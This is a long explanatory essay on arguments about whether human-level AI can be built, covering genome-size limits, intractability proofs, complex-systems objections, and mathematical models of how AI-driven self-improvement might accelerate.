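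The third step is wrong as stated. He describes the compression as lossless, but lossless programs shrink DNA by only around a fifth, because the copies of a repeated sequence have picked up different mutations. A better defence of his figure is that most of the genome seems to do very little. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection preserves roughly 8 per cent of it, or about 60 million bytes. His main point holds even without compression, since 750 million bytes is still far too little to list the brain's connections one by one.

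### A genome is not a blueprint

The developmental biologist PZ Myers attacked an earlier version of the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* (2010). He argued that the genome contains molecular tools and conditional instructions that make cells respond to their surroundings, not a design for the brain. The brain takes shape through interactions between cells, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these. He said Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get from the genome to a brain.

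A gene alone doesn't determine even a protein. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* calls genomic "encoding" a metaphor, because a gene reliably yields its protein only if conditions in and around the cell are normal.

Kurzweil replied that journalists had misreported him. He said he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, only to use the genome's size as a limit on how complicated the brain's design could be. The neurologist Steven Novella points out in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that the two men agree on the practical point that reverse-engineering the brain requires examining brains.

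Kurzweil seems mostly right on the narrower question. The egg and the womb supply machinery and suitable conditions, but they are largely products of genes too, and it's hard to see where else a vast amount of design information could come from. Experience adds a great deal to the brain after birth, but that is learning, which a machine could do too.

A short description can still be very hard to find. A random 32-character password contains almost no information compared with a genome, yet nobody can guess it. Kurzweil's limit is a good answer to the claim that scientists must explain every circuit separately, but it doesn't show how long they will need to discover the rules that generate the circuits.

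### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues in Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested how far a short code can specify a working network. They first compared how much information a genome can hold with how much it would take to list every neural connection. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, easily enough to list the connections among its 302 neurons, which takes at most 9 × 10⁴ bits. The human genome holds on the order of 10⁹ bits, too few to list the connections of the cortex, which would take at least 10¹⁵.

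Human genes must therefore specify rules for wiring instead of individual wires. Simple rules can cover any number of neurons. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. But a grid can't do much, and many animals are born with elaborate skills, such as spiders, which can build webs soon after hatching.

To look for rules that produce useful networks, the team used a large network that performs a task and a much smaller one that plays the part of the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, which stand for molecules on a cell's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training goes in a loop:

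1. The large network trains on its task for several steps.
2. The small network trains to predict the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Its predictions replace the large network's weights, and the loop starts again.

The researchers then measured how well the large network performed "at birth", with weights that came entirely from the small network:

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct at birth | Correct after ordinary training |
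|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy in each case. When the team shuffled the weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged and not just their typical sizes.

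These results make it more believable that a compact genome can produce a capable brain, but the compression still falls far short of what the cortex would need. The rules were also quite specialised. A network that started from the rules for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. However, the early-layer rules for recognising photographs did help a network learn to read house numbers.

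How the team found the rules matters more to the complexity brake than how short the rules were. They started with large networks and compressed them during training, rather than discovering a compact code and growing an able network from it. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) reports that nobody had yet reproduced the way evolution discovers powerful network designs. So the experiment supports Kurzweil on the size of the design but doesn't provide a quick way to read it.

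### Does building require understanding?

The dispute over the genome matters only if someone has to work out the brain's design. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected that premise within days of the original article, arguing that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. The evidence on brains so far favours Allen and Greaves. Modellers have had the worm's connectome for decades and still can't determine from it what each connection does.

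But they were too pessimistic about the third route, building from scratch. The year after their article, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, and AlphaGo and the language models followed. Engineers built all of these before there was a detailed science of cognition. They understood the training procedure but not how the trained network would do its task, which they still only partly understand.

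Modern AI resembles Kurzweil's picture of a small design that produces something much larger. A basic program for training a language model takes fewer than a thousand lines, although it depends on large software libraries, much as a genome depends on a working cell. The weights of the language model underlying Centaur take up about 140 billion bytes. Most of that information comes from what people have written rather than from what the programmers knew about thinking. Engineers improved these systems largely by using more computation, which is consistent with Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

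A defender of the brake can answer that none of these systems has reached the human level, so the hard part still lies ahead. Scholars disagree about whether any has. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues conclude that language models already have human-level intelligence. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes a related dispute over whether language models have passed Turing's test and whether passing it would show intelligence.

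The premise has held up poorly, however that dispute is resolved. Allen and Greaves thought the AI of their day lacked breadth, and expected that achieving it would require a much deeper understanding of cognition. But language models can translate, write programs and discuss law, and they acquired that breadth through training. A lack of understanding may still slow engineers later, for example when they need to find out why a system fails or change one ability without damaging others.

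Understanding minds may be as hard as Allen and Greaves thought. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) explains a result by Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij. Even if psychologists had complete, error-free records of behaviour, working out which cognitive processes produced it would be computationally intractable, and in some cases no algorithm could do it. This result is a formal analogue of the complexity brake, but it concerns explaining minds rather than imitating what they do.

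### A proof that learning from people is intractable

Three of the same researchers have since argued that the engineers' task is intractable too. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system by machine learning. They ask whether she could succeed even under ideal conditions, without the usual practical complications.

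Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, starts with a source of examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She also has a limit on how long her program may be. She has to find a program within that limit that picks human-like behaviour in new situations more often than guessing would:

probability that the program's choice is human-like ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ all possible behaviours) + ε

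Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 of them are human-like in a typical situation. Guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so she needs 5 per cent plus ε. The margin ε can be very small, and can even shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of their length, such as 1/n² for descriptions of n bits. Her learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either. This is a much lower standard than human-level AI, so a proof that she can't meet it would be a very strong result.

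Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in 10 microseconds. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same machine about 40 trillion years.

The argument that AI-by-Learning is intractable relies on a large class of problems called NP. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of these problems, though finding one may take a very long time. Filling in an enormous sudoku grid is an example. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way to solve it would provide a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

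The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, for which Shuichi Hirahara had established hardness in 2022. It involves a source of paired data, in which each string of bits x comes with a single bit y, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program always predicts y correctly from x, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. The argument then runs as follows:

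1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each x as a situation and each y as the human-like behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours, so guessing is right half the time.
3. Run the learning method on samples from the source and keep the program it produces.
4. Test that program on fresh samples. If it clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect short program must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If repeated attempts yield no such program, there almost certainly isn't one.
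5. This decides Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and so would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. If no such method exists, neither does Dr. Ingenia's.

The test in step 4 is easy to carry out. A program that is right 51 per cent of the time would get about 51,000 of 100,000 fresh samples right, while guessing by coin toss would get 50,000, give or take about 160.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". They don't deny that thinking is a kind of computation. They want psychologists to use AI as a source of precise theories about the mind and to stop treating trained systems as minds.

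### The gap in the proof

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails at step 2. The learning method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Some of those sources use a code designed to make their output unpredictable. A method could be excellent at learning from people and still fail on such data, just as a child who can learn any language will not learn to predict encrypted messages.

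His most effective example replaces human behaviour with labels for the photographs in ImageNet, the collection used in AlexNet's contest. The proof uses no facts about people, so its mathematics would be the same. It would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although networks have been doing it since 2012. The same reasoning would apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

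The theorem establishes that no fast method can learn every source that looks learnable. Researchers have known of similar results since the 1980s. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the cases that matter. In the Boolean satisfiability problem, for example, one has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every statement in a list is true. This is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if each statement mentions at most two variables.

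Human behaviour has a great deal of this helpful structure. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Learning methods also have built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, that can suit the structure of the data. Convolution, for example, suits photographs because it treats every part of a picture alike. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, the theorem shows that learning a model of cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification is important because every network is trained with such assumptions.

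Van Rooij has stressed that the sources in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because a computer has to be able to sample from them quickly. Guerzhoy replies that a source can meet this condition and still produce strings of symbols that no person would. Van Rooij and her co-authors have continued to rely on the theorem in later papers, but the condition doesn't restrict the proof to sources that resemble human behavior.

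One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour itself contains unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can with pen and paper, but the written steps could go into the training data and make learning easier. If the steps and the secret key stay hidden, no learner could predict the result, but neither could another person, so a learner that failed to predict it could still be human-like.

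Some evidence also counts against a literal reading of the theorem, which concerns doing slightly better than chance. Centaur predicted people's choices in some experiments far better than chance, and language models do the same with people's next words. A defender can fairly reply that the theorem describes how the resources needed for learning grow as situations get longer and more varied, so success in a few experiments doesn't refute it. But that growth alone doesn't determine the resources needed for situations of the size people actually face.

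Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from records of what people do. It would not rule out scanning a brain, or learning through self-play as AlphaGo Zero did. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, that learning human behaviour is tractable. Nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to prove either result.

### Minds as complex systems

The most sweeping objection comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, by any method that runs on a computer. In outline, their argument is:

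1. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour well enough.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

By "complex" they mean more than complicated. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that they give such systems:

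- The system evolves, gaining and losing elements and even kinds of element.
- Its elements play different roles, and how they interact depends on those roles.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it together.
- Averaging over its possible states doesn't predict the path it will take.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
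- It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. If the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, for example, an initial error of 0.1 degrees becomes 12.8 degrees after a week. Halving the initial error keeps the forecast useful for only one more day. Landgrebe and Smith think any attempt to approximate a brain will fail for a similar reason, because the approximation will diverge from reality exponentially.

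Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The AI researcher Walid Saba found the case persuasive, and in his review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Saba, 2022) he calls it perhaps the strongest argument anyone has made against human-level AI.

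Other reviewers think the impossibility claim goes well beyond the evidence. The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, distinguishes logical limits from the limits of current knowledge. One logical limit, which mathematicians have proved, is that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds no proof of this kind in the book. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics now known. They support the stronger claim by citing physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, but people before Newton couldn't have foreseen the calculus either. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay on the book, also leaves open whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems.

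Rapaport also questions whether a model needs to be so accurate. People are poor at predicting complex systems, yet they drive cars and hold conversations. A self-driving car must have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a mathematical guarantee against accidents. All models leave things out, and a mind that tried to represent everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

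Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. In their view, nobody can model even how a foraging parrot deals immediately with a new situation, so there is not even an approximation to accept. That is a fair reply to Rapaport's emphasis on perfection, but it doesn't answer his question about whether engineers need the model at all.

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, supports this point with an analogy to hurricanes. Meteorologists can't predict weeks ahead where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, chaos might prevent anyone from copying one person's brain exactly without preventing anyone from building a new mind of the same general type. For AI, the relevant type is systems with human-level intelligence, which needn't be as complex as people. Simon also doubts that useful approximations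 are as scarce as the argument requires. Even the motion of three bodies under gravity has no general exact solution, yet approximations were good enough for NASA to fly a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022.

Even if a mind must be complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a computer may be able to produce that complexity. Simon points to the Game of Life, in which simple rules for switching the squares of a grid on and off produce very complex patterns. He also finds several of the seven features in neural networks, particularly during training. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only produce output that resembles a complex system's, while the machine itself remains a "logic system" that people designed to behave predictably.

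The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that engineers can build only what they can predict. Engineers wrote every line of the program that trains a language model, and they know the exact arithmetic it performs. But they have no theory for predicting what the trained model will write, and usually have to run it to find out. They also trained it without a predictive model of the human brain.

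Language provides the clearest test so far. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book came out, and language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they still make mistakes. The second edition keeps the core argument and describes language models as narrow AI that calculates likely sequences of symbols and understands nothing. Some of the book's other examples have held up better, such as the claim that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground, which no machine does yet.

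The evidence supports only the narrower claim that chaos may well prevent an emulation from continuing to do exactly what the original person would have done. It doesn't show that human-like minds are permanently out of reach for computers, which would follow if every step of the argument were sound. As Simon points out, this divergence is a serious difficulty for people who hope to survive as a digital copy. It matters much less to a company that wants to emulate a chip designer, because the emulation might make different choices from hers within a day and still design chips as well as she does.

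## How self-improvement would compound

Suppose engineers build machines that can do AI research as well as people can. Whether each improvement then comes sooner than the last depends on how much better it makes the machines at research and how much harder the next one is to find.

Solomonoff's speed explosion is the simplest case because it leaves out the difficulty of each improvement. The doublings in speed take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and each takes half the time left before the end of year four.

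That tidy series is a later simplification, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The original model, by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is about the number of researchers as well as the price of computing. He assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computing every four years if the research community stays the same size, and that a community twice as large would cut this to two years. A fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers, who join the human ones:

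yearly growth of the community = budget × computing per dollar

growth rate of computing per dollar = 0.173 × size of the community

The community starts at a size of 1, representing all human computer scientists. A budget of 1 would buy enough artificial researchers in one year, at the starting price, to equal that community. Solomonoff calculates that with this budget the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Exact solutions give times about a tenth of a year shorter.

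Solomonoff's equations predict an infinite number of researchers, but he wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He still thought it very likely that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. His model assumes that a given number of researchers can keep improving computers by the same percentage each year, however good the computers already are. If later improvements need more work, each doubling may not take less time than the last.

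### What has to hold

Chalmers's proportionality thesis makes a similar assumption, that the ability to design intelligent systems keeps pace with intelligence. This doesn't have to remain true for ever for machines to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, and each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

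Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. In his example, Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. But Turing drew on centuries of mathematics and worked with skilled engineers, so the example doesn't isolate what a better brain contributes.

The thesis also leaves out time. The 49 generations could take 49 days or 49 decades. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed a formula that includes it:

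rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate of improvement. If the system does its own research, its optimization power rises with its intelligence. If its optimization power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, it will improve twice as fast, but if recalcitrance doubles too, the rate won't change. The formula is nearly true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone estimates how both quantities change.

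### The growth equation

Economists often use an equation that combines the two effects in a single number:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here A is a measure of capability, such as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the initial speed, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on A. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2ᵖ, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase. Each doubling therefore takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long at p = 1.2 and 1.15 times as long at p = 0.8.

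Small differences in p have large effects after enough doublings. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go as follows:

| p | The tenth doubling takes | A thousandfold gain takes | A millionfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years | 101 years |

At p = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. At p = 1, growth is exponential. At p = 0.8, growth is slower than exponential but never stops. This slowdown is much milder than the one in Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the last and the machines soon reach a ceiling. No value of p produces such a ceiling, so anyone who expects a hard limit needs a different equation.

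The value of p depends on how research works. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how to derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two letters stand for different ways in which research can disappoint:

- λ measures duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.6 they make only 1.52 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
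- β measures how quickly ideas run out. At β = 0, the same researchers could keep raising A by the same percentage every year. At β = 0.4, their percentage falls to 76 per cent of its previous value each time A doubles.

Growth therefore slows if β is above zero and the number of human researchers stays fixed. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth, which technology itself had made possible.

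When the researchers are programs, their number can grow much faster. If A is algorithmic efficiency and C is the compute available, the amount of AI labour is L = CA, because programs that need half as much compute can run in twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, p is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, which multiplies their progress by 1.52, but harder problems multiply it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by 15 per cent, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6 instead, the extra researchers multiply progress by 1.32 and the harder problems multiply it by 0.66. The growth rate then falls by 13 per cent, and the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long.

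So p is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Researchers usually put this in terms of r = λ/β, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The condition for acceleration is then that r exceeds 1, and much of the work on self-improvement consists of attempts to estimate r. But r doesn't determine how strong the acceleration is. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If both are half as large, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

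In the models Ord discusses, λ is at most 1, which seems reasonable for people. Solomonoff suspected that it could exceed 1 for machines. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that two scientists who work more or less separately are about twice as productive as one, but that the parts of a single large machine could share everything they know in full detail. Multiplying such a machine's capacity by n would then multiply its output by much more than n. Copies of today's language models mostly communicate in text, much as people do, so they have little of this advantage.

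The derivation simplifies by assuming that AI does all the research and that the research needs compute only to run more copies of the AI, although experiments need compute too. It also models only gains in efficiency, and a million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have a brilliant idea. Ord says this kind of model describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

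### Accelerating for ever without reaching infinity

In the growth equation, anything faster than an exponential reaches infinity by a fixed date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A, and that other equations don't have the same consequence. One of them is

dA/dt = A log A

This could describe a population of A researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of their number. If A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after one year, it reaches 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. After ten years, A has doubled 1,023 times. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A remains finite at every date.

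An equation leads to a singularity if A grows without limit in a finite time. That time is the sum of the times for each small increase in A, each of which is the size of the increase divided by the speed of growth at that point. At p = 1.2, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last, so the total is finite. For A log A, doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly in the proportions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so A never reaches a singularity.

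Kurzweil preferred A log A for this reason. Although he is associated with the word "singularity", he wrote in 2003 that it was hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The difference matters mathematically but would be hard to notice in practice, because a process that doubled 1,023 times in ten years would have hit some physical limit long before then. Ord agrees that something will stop any real process first. He defends the equations as descriptions of a limited period of growth, which might be brief but cover an enormous range of capability.

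### How long each round takes

All these equations model improvement as continuous, as if a machine grew slightly more capable every second and used the gain at once. But in AI research, improvements mostly come in rounds. A company trains a system, the system helps design the next one, and the company trains that. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that other researchers have neglected it.

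Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. If improvement is continuous, p is 2 and A reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If every round takes a year, A goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the next four. A grows extremely fast but can't reach infinity, because by any date the machines have completed only a finite number of rounds, and each has added a finite amount.

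The first nuclear reactor illustrates how much generation time matters. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts that in the reactor at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because growth depended on the small share that atoms released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky expects an AI's rounds of self-improvement to be short, since it could rewrite its own software without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

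According to Ord, growth that comes in rounds reaches infinity by a fixed date only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
2. The gains, added together, exceed every limit.

Capability can't reach infinity in a finite time if generation times shrink too slowly, however large the gain in each generation. Moravec worked on a version of this problem in 1999. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first round's time, which add up to infinity. If it is n² times as fast, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and together they take only 1.64 times as long as the first. In Solomonoff's series, where each round takes half as long as the last, capability would reach infinity in four years even if each round added only one unit.

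Whether a process would eventually reach infinity is a poor guide to how fast it will grow over any period that people care about. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01 and the nth round adds only 1/n to A, which is just enough to meet both conditions. If the first round takes a year, A becomes infinite after about a century. But after 13 and a half years and a million rounds, A has gained only about 14 units.

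Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly hit a floor. Designing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of the system and the improvements would soon run out. He therefore considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through these phases:

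1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it. Generation times get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. AI does all of it, and generation times can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

To put numbers on the middle phases, suppose each round doubles A. The first round takes 12 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, but no round can take less than 2 months. The rounds reach this floor after 17 doublings, which take 8 years and 4 months and raise A about 131,000-fold. From then on, A doubles every two months, growing 64-fold a year. By the end of year ten, when A would have become infinite without the floor, it has grown about 134-million-fold.

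The floor therefore rules out a singularity, but change could still be very rapid. Ord thinks even a fixed speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve stayed the same, every year would bring a decade of progress.

His phases aren't based on data, and he assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If the factor shrinks, as it would if ideas ran out quickly, the third phase might be slower or not happen at all. Dividing progress into rounds is also somewhat artificial, since a company can use AI to improve its chips, training methods and scaffolds at the same time, in overlapping rounds of different lengths.

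An approaching singularity would be hard to recognise from measurements, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole course and measurements cover only part of it. Suppose some measure of capability, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date, but many people would see the early figures as the start of a curve that goes to infinity. Ord concludes that an estimate of p above 1 is some evidence of an explosion but can't confirm one. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

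### The choice of measure

The shape of the curve also depends on what A measures. Ord gives the example of chess program ratings, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by 1.78 each year.

Whether a quantity reaches infinity doesn't depend on that choice, because if it does, so does its logarithm. But it can depend on other choices of measure. Suppose a program fails at one task in 10, a later version at one in 100 and a third at one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between failures could rise faster and faster and become infinite on some date. The success rate would go from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent and reach 100 on the same date, when the program would simply have stopped making mistakes on tasks of that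 kind.

Ord thinks the same could happen with the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

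An explosion in algorithmic efficiency could also leave a system below the human level in some fields. Unlimited efficiency would amount to unlimited compute, which would solve many problems. But much recent training relies on answers that a program can check, and more compute might not help in fields where nobody can reliably score an answer.

### Returns on better brains

The evolution of the human brain is the only known case in which something reached human-level intelligence, so it is natural to look there for evidence about returns. Yudkowsky argues that the returns were high:

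1. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals.
2. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.
3. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, so greater intelligence didn't require hundreds of times more hardware.
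4. A mind that could use each gain to improve itself further should therefore accelerate.

He supports this by pointing to the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20 per cent of the body's total. When a mutation made part of the brain more efficient, natural selection could have shrunk the brain and kept the same abilities, which would have saved food. Brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy and that better "algorithms" in the brain made additional brain tissue more valuable.

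Yudkowsky considers the objection that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. He replies that the returns can't have fallen very far, because mutations with tiny advantages usually die out. If each improvement in the brain had helped only slightly, evolution would have nearly stopped. He allows an exception for mate choice, since if people preferred the cleverest available mates, a slightly better brain could have brought many more children without being much more useful for anything else.

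The evidence counts against steeply diminishing returns, but the last step of the argument needs more than that. If the pressure of natural selection was constant and intelligence rose linearly, then β = 1 in Jones's equation. If the mind then takes over improving itself, p = 1 + λ − 1 = λ, so growth is exponential if λ is 1 and slower if λ is less than 1. Acceleration would require intelligence to have risen faster than linearly.

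Yudkowsky thinks the record of brain sizes looks either straight or slightly curved upwards. But he also says that selection on brains almost certainly increased, which could produce an upward curve without any increase in returns. The record is therefore compatible with values of p above and below 1. It also consists of skulls and tools, and nobody knows how to convert those into a scale of intelligence on which a straight line would be meaningful.

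He also uses the record to argue that AI progress wouldn't naturally stop at the human level. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*, because evolution covered that last stretch quickly compared with everything before it. This is reasonable for engineers who follow evolution's route, but the builders of language models didn't follow it.

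### Brains or culture

The economist Robin Hanson draws a different lesson from human history. He attributes much of human success to culture, the knowledge that people share and pass on. No individual could work out from scratch how to build a ship, let alone a computer. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement in 2008 blog posts that were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

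Human brains were already roughly today's size 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and computers are less than a century old. Brains barely changed while technology went from spears to spacecraft, so larger brains can't explain why progress sped up, although they may have been necessary for it.

In a 2006 email, *Two draft papers*, Hanson applied this to a machine that improves itself in isolation. The machine's parts could exchange ideas easily. But people already share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with anybody else, and most innovation still comes from ideas that many people share. The machine would therefore need an enormous advantage in internal communication to outpace the rest of the world. This is also a reason to doubt Solomonoff's hope that one large machine would be far more productive than many separate scientists.

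Hanson's favourite historical case is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used them. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team broke up. Hanson writes that the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He thinks most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

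Yudkowsky argues that Engelbart failed because his loop was too weak. The tools helped the team write and communicate, but the same human brains still had to do the thinking. A program that improves its own reasoning would change the thinking itself, which is the main part of the job. This distinction is fair, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about such a program. It does show that someone can understand very early how tools might improve each other and still get almost no acceleration.

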